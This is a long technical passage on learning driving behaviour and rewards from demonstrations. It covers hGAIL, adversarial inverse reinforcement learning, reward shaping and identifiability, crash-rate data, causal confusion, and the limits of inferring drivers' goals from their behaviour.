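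Couto and Antonelo trained hGAIL in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested it in another. The demonstrations totalled 36 minutes and came from a program that followed a dense line of points with a standard feedback controller. On roads without traffic, hGAIL completed 47 of 48 turns in the new town. Cloning with a generated top-down view completed 24, while GAIL working directly from the camera images completed 4, so the top-down view made the task learnable.

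With cars, pedestrians and traffic lights added, hGAIL's driving score in the new town was 45%, almost the same as the demonstrator's 46%. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations, and the two again differed in safety despite their similar scores. hGAIL hit 0.98 vehicles and 0.17 pedestrians per kilometre, against 0.31 vehicles and no pedestrians for the demonstrator. These rates are uncertain because they come from only two trained agents. hGAIL also completed 66% of its routes, against the demonstrator's 82%, and a car that gets stuck early has less distance in which to collect penalties.

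hGAIL's designers built in some of its caution. Training runs ended after any infraction, and if the infraction was a collision, an extra loss term favoured slowing down in the steps before the collision. Couto and Antonelo note that the rules for ending a run strongly influence what the agent learns. The policy also received separate signals for traffic lights, pedestrians and vehicles ahead. Its demonstrator braked for pedestrians and vehicles whenever they came close enough to trigger a rule, so it had no hidden concern for safety that hGAIL could recover.

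## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: can the reward be extracted?

Most of the systems described so far produce a driving policy but no reward. An engineer who wanted to use the same recordings to train a policy for a loaded van would need a reward. GAIL's discriminator can't supply one, because after perfect training it rates everything the demonstrator does as equally good. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) changed the form of the discriminator so that it would still contain a reward after training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), recovered the true reward in small artificial problems, but recovering a driver's reward would require conditions that ordinary traffic mostly doesn't meet.

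### A discriminator that contains the policy

GAIL's discriminator is an unrestricted network. AIRL's has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ]

Training adjusts only the score f. The algorithm already knows π(a | s), the learner's current probability of taking the action, and fills it in. The two training steps then alternate as in GAIL, with the log-odds as the learner's reward:

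log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the learner's own actions is the entropy of its policy, so the learner is doing maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as its reward.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator gives D = 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But here D = 0.5 requires exp f to equal π, which by now is the demonstrator's policy π_E. So

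f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

For the driver who brakes behind a slowing van 90% of the time, GAIL's final reward is 0.69 for both braking and carrying on. AIRL's final score is −0.11 for braking and −2.30 for carrying on, so it still reflects the driver's preference for braking.

In the maximum causal entropy model, log π_E(a | s) equals the *advantage* of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) is the value of the state. Among the solutions to Ho and Ermon's inverse problem, this is the one that amounts to "do whatever the demonstrator tends to do". Fu and colleagues call it a heavily "entangled" reward, because the score for each action depends on what the best policy would do in the training environment. It combines an action's immediate payoff with the benefit of where the action leads.

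### Why many rewards fit one driver

That separation is impossible from behaviour alone, because of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ(s), called a *potential*, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Both rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. The proof, which Kang gives in this form, starts from the equation that defines the original values:

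Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Guess that the new values are Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every action's Q in a state adds that number to V, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Then

r̃(s, a) + γE[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′)] + γE[Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

The guess therefore satisfies the equation for the new reward, which has only one bounded solution. The policy is proportional to exp Q̃, which is exp Q multiplied by exp Φ(s). Because exp Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The argument also works for a driver who always takes the best action, if V is the largest Q instead of the log-sum.

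Conversely, if two rewards produce the same policy, then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂, because both equal log π. Hence Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state. If we call this difference Φ(s), the defining equation gives r₁ − r₂ = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]. Shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity under fixed dynamics. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and the machine-learning version to Cao and colleagues (2021). More recordings from the same roads make the estimate of π more accurate but provide no information about Φ.

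### The same reward on ice

Shaping stops being harmless when the dynamics change. Suppose a car is either at a safe distance from the car ahead or close behind it. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the potential is Φ(close) = 10 and Φ(safe) = 0.

| State and action | Next state on a dry road | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, stay back | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, approach | Close | 0 | −9 |
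| Close, brake | Safe | −1 | 9 |
| Close, hold | Close | −2 | −1 |

On a dry road, the best plan after approaching is to brake, so approaching is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 under the true reward and −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9 under the shaped one. Staying back is worth 0 under both. From the close position, braking is worth 1.9 more than holding under both, so we could not distinguish the two rewards from any recording of this driver on dry roads.

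On ice, braking leaves the car close to the car ahead. Under the true reward, braking forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, so approaching is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and the driver should stay back. Under the shaped reward, braking forever is worth 90, so approaching is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72. A car trained on the shaped reward would approach the car ahead and then brake forever.

The table's 9 for braking includes the benefit of getting back to a safe distance, even when the car doesn't get there. A reward that used the actual next state would avoid this mistake. Braking that leaves the car close would get a reward of −1 + 10 − 9 = 0, and staying back would again be the best plan. Shaping calculated from the actual next state is therefore also safe, so Fu and colleagues go too far when they state that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the current state.

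AIRL's score f corresponds to the potential Φ = −V. If we ignore the entropy bonus, Φ(close) is 1, and the table has −0.9 for approaching, 0 for braking and −1.9 for holding. On ice, a car trained on this table would still stay back, but approaching would be worth −0.9 instead of −9. If an engineer added a bonus of 1 for catching up with traffic, the car would approach, although under the true reward approaching would still be worth −8.

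### Splitting the score

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to build the shaping into the discriminator, so that the reward can be separated from it:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h serves as −Φ. If the true reward depends only on the state, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The score can then equal this advantage, with g = r and h = V. After training, the engineer discards h and uses g to train a policy for the new conditions.

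The split does not isolate the reward if g can also depend on the action. For any h, setting g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γh(s′) + h(s) produces the same score, so training cannot identify the right h.

The discriminator learns only to distinguish the demonstrator from the current learner, so it can stop penalizing the learner's earlier mistakes. A new policy trained from scratch will make those mistakes again, so Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

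### Tests of the extracted reward

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where any action taken in one particular state earned 1 and everything else earned 0. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped version when g could also depend on the action. They then used each learned reward to train new policies under new, randomly drawn dynamics. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the shaped reward led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random.

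Two harder tests used simulated bodies. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers moved a wall after the demonstrations to block the old path. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the average scores in *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*. Higher scores are better.

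| Policy in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it led to 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. The ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. No demonstration contained that gait, so the reward must have captured something about moving forwards. In the maze, the state-action reward did no better than GAIL's old policy, as expected from the shaping theorem.

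The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because only AIRL's policies were trained in the changed environment. When nothing changed between demonstration and test, the unrestricted version of AIRL and GAIL imitated about equally well. But the state-only version, which transfers best, imitated worse on HalfCheetah, scoring 892 against the unrestricted version's 1,840. Fu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may arise because the usual reward for that task includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward can't represent.

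The maze result may also be fragile. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* listed a transfer score of only 6 for AIRL, compared with 96 for a newer method, TRIRL. The listing doesn't describe the set-up, so it is weak evidence about why AIRL scored so low.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help*, made the fairer comparison using 3,186 real voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch and measured how often it reached its destination on voyages by ships outside the training data. The agent succeeded in 81% of cases with AIRL's state-only reward and 62% with GAIL's −log(1 − D), while an agent moving at random succeeded in 9%.

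GAIL's 62% would be surprising if its discriminator ended up flat, but real training stops short of the optimum. The inputs included each ship's position relative to its destination, so the discriminator could have learned to favour getting closer. The test also kept the rudder working as it had in the demonstrations, so no change in dynamics corresponded to braking on ice. And reaching port doesn't show whether a reward reflects a captain's caution about sea ice.

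The ranking depended heavily on the measure. A simple linear reward produced the most realistic complete routes, but an agent trained on it learned to loiter in high-reward areas, and its success rate fell from a peak of 38.5% to 17.5%. Differences between demonstrators also may not reflect different objectives. In the same study, some ships were consistently faster than others, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the route. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues suggest that apparent differences between drivers may likewise reflect roads and traffic.

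### When the split is unique

Kang works out when g must equal the true reward. Suppose training has reached its optimum, the true reward depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome. Then every transition from s to s′ satisfies

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Write Δ = h − V and δ = g − r for the errors in the two parts. The equation becomes

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

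If s can lead to either x or y, depending on the action, Δ must be the same at x and y, because δ(s) doesn't depend on the action. When links of this kind connect all the states, Δ is a constant c and δ is (1 − γ)c everywhere, so AIRL has found the true reward up to a constant. That constant can still matter if runs end early, because it brings back the bias towards longer or shorter runs.

Kang shows that the result fails without any one of four conditions.

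**A state-only reward.** Drivers care about some things that depend on the action, such as how hard they brake. In the ice example, the penalty for braking is 1 smaller than the penalty for holding. With a state-only g, the preference for braking over holding, measured in log-odds, equals the preference for staying back over approaching, since both come from γ(h(safe) − h(close)). The driver's actual preferences differ by 1, so AIRL could not reproduce this driver exactly. Adding the car's current acceleration to the state would help, but Kuefler and colleagues left out the previous action because their policies relied on it too heavily. Collisions and short gaps are states, so requiring a state-only reward is less of an obstacle for safety than for comfort.

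**Deterministic dynamics.** In traffic, the next state also depends on what other people do. AIRL's h(s′) then varies with chance, while its target, log π_E(a | s), does not, so an exact match may be impossible. Kang notes that a later variant replaces h(s′) with its expected value. This fixes the mismatch but still doesn't make the split unique, because the error equation becomes

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′) | s, a]

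for every action a. The reward is unique only if a constant Δ is the only one whose expected value is the same for all actions. Kang calls this a *completeness* condition.

Traffic can easily violate it. Suppose the van ahead brakes at random, whatever the driver behind does. If h is wrong by some amount whenever the van's brake lights are on, the expected error is the same for every action the driver could take. So g could contain a large reward for the van braking without contradicting any behaviour in the data. This is harmless as long as the van doesn't react to the learner. If it does react, a car trained on g might cut in front of the van to make it brake.

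The links must connect all the states. On an open road they often would, because a driver can speed up or slow down a little from almost any situation. But if the other cars follow a recording, every state at frame 50 leads to a state at frame 51, so no state can lead to both frame 51 and frame 52. The links therefore never cross between frames, and the learned reward can have a different constant error in each frame. A reward learned in replayed traffic can thus be wrong about anything the other drivers do, and again the error would show only once those drivers react.

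Every state must also come both before and after another state. A crash that ends the run has no next state, so the training data never constrain g at the crash. The discriminator puts whatever it learns about how bad a crash is into h, which the engineer discards before training the new policy. An absorbing state after the crash would supply the missing transition, but that state has to be linked to the others too. All this assumes that the data include crashes, which are rare among careful drivers.

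Recovering the reward also depends on training reaching the optimum exactly. Short of the optimum, f reflects the state of the adversarial training instead of the demonstrator's advantage. Driving policies never match their demonstrators exactly, as their collision rates show. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) found that the unsplit version of AIRL struggled to infer an informative reward even in two-player poker, where the rules are fixed but the cards are random and partly hidden. They added a cloning loss and, where the true rewards were available, trained f to match them. That training can't be used for a driver, whose true rewards are unknown.

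### Fixing one price in advance

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one *anchor action* in each state. Kang's example is a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines. The anchor is replacement, whose cost the researcher specifies in advance. Call the anchor action in state s a₀. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The demonstrator's choices give the differences in value between actions: Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = log π_E(a | s) − log π_E(a₀ | s).
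2. The anchor gives an equation for the value of each state: V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π_E(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀]. Everything in it except V is known, and it has one solution.
3. The remaining rewards follow from r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

This works with random dynamics and with rewards that depend on actions. It requires that γ and the dynamics are known, and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy choice rule and in every state sometimes takes the anchor action.

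In the ice example, suppose we know that staying back earns 0 and holding earns −2. The shaped table has −1 for holding, so shaping raised that entry by 1. Shaping adds Φ(close) − 0.9Φ(close), or a tenth of Φ(close), so Φ(close) must be 10. Removing the shaping restores 0 for approaching and −1 for braking.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, because any preferences the driver shows are compatible with any anchor values. The choice of anchor doesn't affect predictions of the driver on the same roads, but it can determine which policy is recommended on ice. An analyst who believed that holding earned −1 would arrive at exactly the shaped table, which leads to the advice to approach and brake forever. Any value above about −1.89 leads to the same advice, so an error of little more than 0.11 is enough to produce it.

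The bus company knows the cost of a new engine from an invoice, but no driving action has a comparable known value in every state. A safety study would be trying to estimate the penalty drivers attach to following too closely, so setting that penalty in advance would partly assume the answer.

### Replies from recent work

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL and attribute its poor transfer in later studies to the reinforcement-learning algorithms used with it. They replace the linking condition with one on the matrix P of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy. They argue that the state-only reward is unique up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They also prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy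 this rank condition.

However, the condition can't be sufficient. If a driver presses the pedals of a car on a transporter that keeps touring the same towns, P has the required rank, but the pedals don't affect where the car goes. The driver's behaviour is therefore consistent with every state-only reward. The proof averages over the driver's actions, which removes the comparison between them, the only evidence about the reward. Roads also differ from the random matrices in the theorem, where almost any state can follow any other.

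Zhang and colleagues' practical advice may still be sound. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the latest policy's experience, then training the new policy with one that reuses old experience. They report that this combination significantly improves transfer on tasks including mazes and the disabled ant. Better optimisation helps reach the optimum, but it can't supply information missing from the demonstrations.

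The reward also remains ambiguous without adversarial training. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) extracts a reward from a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. The paper proves that, for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, an ideal version of the method ranks the actions within each state correctly. It can't compare states, however, because it recovers Q only up to an unknown offset c(s) for each state. Using the result directly as a reward can therefore change the best behaviour even on the original road. For example, a large offset in states close to the car ahead would make tailgating attractive. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues subtract a baseline for each state and use the result only to compare actions.

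Observing the demonstrator under different dynamics resolves the ambiguity more directly. In the ice example, shaping changes the reward for braking by Φ(close) − 0.9Φ(safe) on a dry road and by 0.1Φ(close) on ice. If the driver's reward is the same in both conditions, these changes must be equal, which requires Φ(close) = Φ(safe) and leaves only a constant undetermined.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which dynamics a researcher should choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their algorithm first tries each of the available dynamics, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. For the available dynamics, the bound on the loss from using the learned reward is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. New dynamics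 may depend on a part of the reward that none of the available ones reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce the resulting error.

They tested the approach on random problems with 20 states and five actions, using 100 demonstrations and then 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two sets of training dynamics, one in which the dynamics all differed from each other to a similar degree and one in which the differences were more uneven.

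| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, one set of dynamics | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferred reward, one set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitation across several dynamics | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inferred reward, each dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward, chosen dynamics throughout | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Here GAIL's reward transferred much worse than a copied policy, unlike in the Arctic test, where the dynamics stayed the same. A reward inferred from a single set of dynamics also did worse than cloning. When the differences were similar, most of the improvement came from the variety of conditions, since even a single policy trained to imitate across them reduced the loss to 4.9. Inferring a reward and choosing the conditions carefully mattered more in the uneven set.

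In a separate maze test, the algorithm often selected mazes whose goals were all blocked. The demonstrator wandered at random in them, which showed that it valued all the other squares equally. The driving equivalent might be a road where braking, the driver's usual response, barely works. Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators that vary road conditions as a natural use, but their tests cover only small problems with known features and simulated demonstrators.

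Recordings of commuters include rain and some ice, but nobody chose those conditions to be informative. The calculation also assumes that the driver knows how the road has changed and has fully adapted. If a driver follows too closely because they haven't noticed the ice, the method will infer that they don't mind being close.

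## What driving records reveal about a driver's safety objective

Even if an algorithm could remove potential shaping and recover the one reward that best explains a driver's record, that reward could still badly misrepresent how much the driver cares about safety. The record probably contains no crashes, includes cues that nearly always appear together, and mixes what the driver wanted with the driver's mistakes. People also don't always drive the way they would like to be driven.

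### How many crashes a record contains

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or 0.19 crashes per 100,000 miles. But the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and a driving log usually follows one car, so the number of vehicles that crash is a better measure. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists that number for the same year. Dividing it by the total mileage gives the number of crashes to expect in 100,000 miles of recordings, about the size of Waymo's San Francisco data set.

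| Type of crash | Vehicles involved, 2024 | Expected in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All, including unreported | 23.3 million | 0.71 |
| Police-reported | 10.9 million | 0.33 |
| Police-reported, non-fatal injury | 3.07 million | 0.093 |
| Fatal | 55,620 | 0.0017 |

If crashes happen independently, a record of this size has a 72% chance of containing no police-reported crash and a 49% chance of containing no crash at all. Measuring the average driver's rate of police-reported crashes to within about 10% would take roughly 100 such crashes, or 30 million miles of driving. These figures are based on national averages, and crash rates may differ on city streets or for professional drivers. Some of the crashes would also be another driver's fault, and being hit from behind at a red light reveals little about what the driver in front cares about.

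Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for learned rewards shows how loosely driving records constrain the penalty for a crash. Their bound multiplies errors in the weights by the curvature of the training loss, which is how quickly the fit gets worse as a weight moves away from its best value. If a feature such as crashing almost never varies in the data, the curvature is close to zero and the bound allows a very large error in that feature's weight.

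Suppose half of all ten-mile trips include one episode of hard braking and one in 30,000 includes a crash. In the simplest case, with deterministic dynamics and unrelated features, the curvature for each feature is proportional to that feature's variance between trips. The variance is 0.25 for hard braking and 0.000033 for crashes, so the same bound allows an error in the crash weight about 87 times as large as in the braking weight.

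### Avoiding collisions or keeping the usual gap

A driver who wants to avoid collisions and one who merely likes a certain gap can leave the same record. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s chooses how many metres, d, to leave behind the car ahead. Each extra metre costs 1 unit, perhaps because other cars cut in, and a crash costs 88,000 units. On a dry road, the probability of a crash is e^(−d/4). The expected cost is then

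88,000 · e^(−d/4) + d

which is lowest at 40 metres. A second driver never thinks about crashes but dislikes every other gap to exactly the degree this formula gives. On dry roads, the two drivers make the same choices, including the same small departures from 40 metres, so no amount of dry-road data can distinguish them.

If rain changes the probability of a crash to e^(−d/6), the first driver drops back to about 58 metres and the second stays at 40. A car that learned the second objective would therefore drive normally on a dry road but follow about 18 metres closer than the first driver in the rain.

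*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* is an example of the same overlap. It simulates two drivers merging, each of whom plans to keep risk below a threshold while holding uncertain beliefs about the other's plans. The drivers kept gaps that depended on their speed, although nobody had programmed a rule about gaps. This result supports the idea that usual gaps can come from concern about risk, but an observer who saw only the gaps could mistake them for a preference about distance.

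Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² when a car pulls out accepts discomfort, and some risk of being hit from behind, to avoid a collision. Any reward function that explains this braking must penalize the collision more than the discomfort and the risk.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove a related result. For each demonstrator, they assume a known limit ε on how far the driving falls short of the best possible discounted reward. They keep only the rewards that respect every demonstrator's limit. A new demonstrator is certain to rule out some of the remaining rewards if

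ε < α / Z

where Z is the number of state-action pairs in the earlier recordings and α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent outside them. One reward that this rules out pays the same amount for everything in the earlier recordings and nothing for anything else. It makes the earlier drivers perfect. Under it, the new driver falls short by α/Z, which is more than the limit allows. So a competent driver's escape from an unfamiliar hazard can refute the reward "do only what earlier drivers did".

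Near misses provide stronger evidence that a driver considers a crash bad than evidence of how bad the driver considers it. Under the maximum-entropy choice rule, a driver who values braking 10 units more than carrying on fails to brake in only about one in 22,000 near misses. A larger crash penalty would be even harder to measure, because the driver is already braking as hard as the car allows.

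Researchers also have to decide what counts as a near miss. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) uses harsh manoeuvres and speed-weighted headways as signs of risk in ordinary driving, with thresholds that adapt over time and across drivers. It found that high-risk cases were still much rarer than ordinary ones. A harsh manoeuvre may be a skilful response to someone else's mistake, or the driver may have looked up from a phone too late.

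### When more information makes driving worse

A driving record can also be misleading about why the driver acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian while a camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on with the brakes. A cloned policy can learn to predict braking from the light, since the two nearly always occur together. On the road, that policy doesn't start braking, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied. If an engineer hides the dashboard from the camera, the policy has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead.

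Adding the previous action to a policy's inputs reproduced the problem in several control tasks and Atari games. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse.

de Haan and colleagues also present results from another group's driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two policies with the same architecture learned from overhead images, but only one of them also received the car's recent positions.

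| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the demonstrator's next action better, but it drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often. Choosing between the two policies by how well they predicted recorded driving would therefore have selected the worse driver. The policy with less information did better on all three driving measures, although the spreads for collisions overlap, so the direction of that difference is less certain.

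Researchers have named several such failures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the *copycat problem*, in which a policy repeats its previous action. In the *inertia problem*, a policy that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It notes that some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift instead, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

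The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to experiment. They train a single network on random subsets of the inputs, so that it contains a policy for every guess about which inputs matter. With 20 inputs, that is about a million guesses. The algorithm then narrows them down in one of two ways:

- It finds states in which the candidate policies disagree most and asks the demonstrator what to do there.
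- It lets the candidates act and favours the inputs used by those that earn the most reward.

The first method needs far fewer questions than DAgger, but someone still has to answer them. The second needs a reward, which is what an inverse method is meant to find.

Adversarial imitation partly protects against misleading cues because the learner practises in a simulator. A policy that waits for its own brake light before braking would never brake in the simulator, and the discriminator could easily detect this. Practice helps less when the misleading cue comes from the surroundings, such as a speed camera outside every school. Waymo's policy without a route input relied on cues in the surrounding traffic, and succeeded until it had to make a different turn in testing.

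Learned rewards can pick up such cues too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which rewards for three robot tasks were learned from people's comparisons between trajectories. The rewards depended on the wrong features even with large numbers of comparisons. Where a driver looks might provide extra evidence. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze recordings to steer a cloned policy towards the relevant parts of an image. A driver who looks at the children and never at the camera is probably not slowing down for the camera, though people can also respond to things they remember or see from the corner of their eye.

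### Separating goals from mistakes

Even if we knew every cue a driver used, we would not know which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π, and has to infer both R and p from it.

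For any reward whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Consider a driver who always follows the car ahead too closely:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and follows closely by reflex |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly this |
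| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Hates doing this but always picks the worst action |
| A realistic planner, reversed | A realistic reward, reversed | Wants to crash and is consistently bad at it |

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether these pairs can be rejected as contrived. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

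1. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so no pair that explains the driver can be much simpler than the driver's policy.
2. Once a program contains the policy, it needs only a few more lines to produce any of the first three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A realistic explanation contains further information, such as how far the driver underestimates stopping distances, so it is probably more complicated.

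The first two steps are close to a proof if the programming language can express these operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people's judgements of rationality are detailed and vary between cultures. But the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the third step. Reversing both a planner and a reward takes only a few extra lines of code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a driver who wants to avoid crashes from one who wants to cause them.

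Observing the driver on different roads can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't establish how much the driver values safety. If the driver keeps the same gap on ice, a false belief about ice in the driver's planner could explain it, even if the driver values safety highly.

A small calculation shows what this means for the standard inverse methods. Suppose braking for a pedestrian is worth q more to the driver than carrying on, and let β measure how reliably the driver picks the better action:

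P(brake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βq))

If the driver brakes 88% of the time, βq is 2. That fits β = 1 and q = 2, β = 0.5 and q = 4, or even β = −1 and q = −2, which would describe a driver who favors the action they value less. Now suppose the driver brakes 99.3% of the time normally but only 88% while using a phone. Maximum causal entropy fixes β at 1, which implies that q fell from 5 to 2 and the driver cares less about pedestrians while using a phone. A more natural explanation, which fits the frequencies equally well, is that q stayed at 5 and β fell to 0.4.

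We confidently prefer the second explanation because we know how phones affect people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a *normative assumption*, and they point out that people must share many of these to understand one another. A driver's goals may therefore still be knowable, but their argument shows that part of the answer has to come from outside the driving record.

A very weak assumption is enough to rule out drivers who want to crash, but it is much harder to tell how much of a driver's tailgating comes from accepting risk and how much from misjudging it. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* suggests that young drivers may wrongly learn that risky driving is acceptable because it so rarely has bad consequences. At the average US rate, someone driving 12,000 miles a year is in a police-reported crash about once every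 25 years. Because crashes are this rare, an algorithm remains uncertain about the driver's objective, and the driver may also misjudge the risk.

### Estimating beliefs along with goals

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to specify in advance which mistakes a person might make. They cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies this idea to attention by estimating, from a driver's actions, which parts of a scene the driver tends to overlook. Its tests use simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The researchers know these drivers' biases, so they can check the estimates, which they couldn't do with real drivers.

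*An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023) estimates a driver's beliefs and preferences together. In *active inference*, an agent holds uncertain beliefs about its situation, updates them from what it observes, and acts to reach the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. On real driving data, the model predicted drivers' control actions significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model. In three of four evaluations, it was about as accurate as neural networks trained by cloning.

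Separating beliefs from preferences therefore need not make predictions much worse. But the cloned networks predicted about as well without separating them, so predictive accuracy is not evidence that the model separated them correctly. The reported agreement between the model's learned distributions and theories of driver behaviour is more relevant, although those theories are assumptions of the same general kind.

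Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys models from economics in which apparent randomness comes from information that the analyst lacks. Under such a model, a lapse by a driver on the phone counts as a sensible choice.

Kim and colleagues' method makes no assumption about the form of a driver's mistakes, but someone has to set a limit on their size. If the limit is too small for a careless driver, the method can discard the true reward, and if it is too large, the method keeps rewards that the driving should have ruled out.

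### What psychologists think drivers regulate

Psychologists have proposed several answers to what a driver tries to control, and each implies a different reward.

*A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* summarises Näätänen and Summala's *zero-risk theory*, which holds that driving is mostly routine. Drivers keep safety margins, such as a time gap to the car ahead, that are large enough to stay comfortable and small enough to make progress, and they feel no risk while everything goes as expected. If the theory is right, a reward for keeping a habitual gap would describe ordinary driving fairly accurately, and concern about collisions would show only when a margin failed.

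Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis* holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to maintain it. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* compares this to a thermostat. Under this theory, a driver whose car gets better brakes will follow other cars more closely. *Evaluation of assistance systems allowing older drivers to intercept moving inter-vehicular space* reports an experiment in which people drove through a gap in crossing traffic. Drivers, especially older ones, left slightly smaller safety margins when they had a display to help them. This result is compatible with risk homeostasis, but the drivers may simply have trusted the display to make a smaller margin safe.

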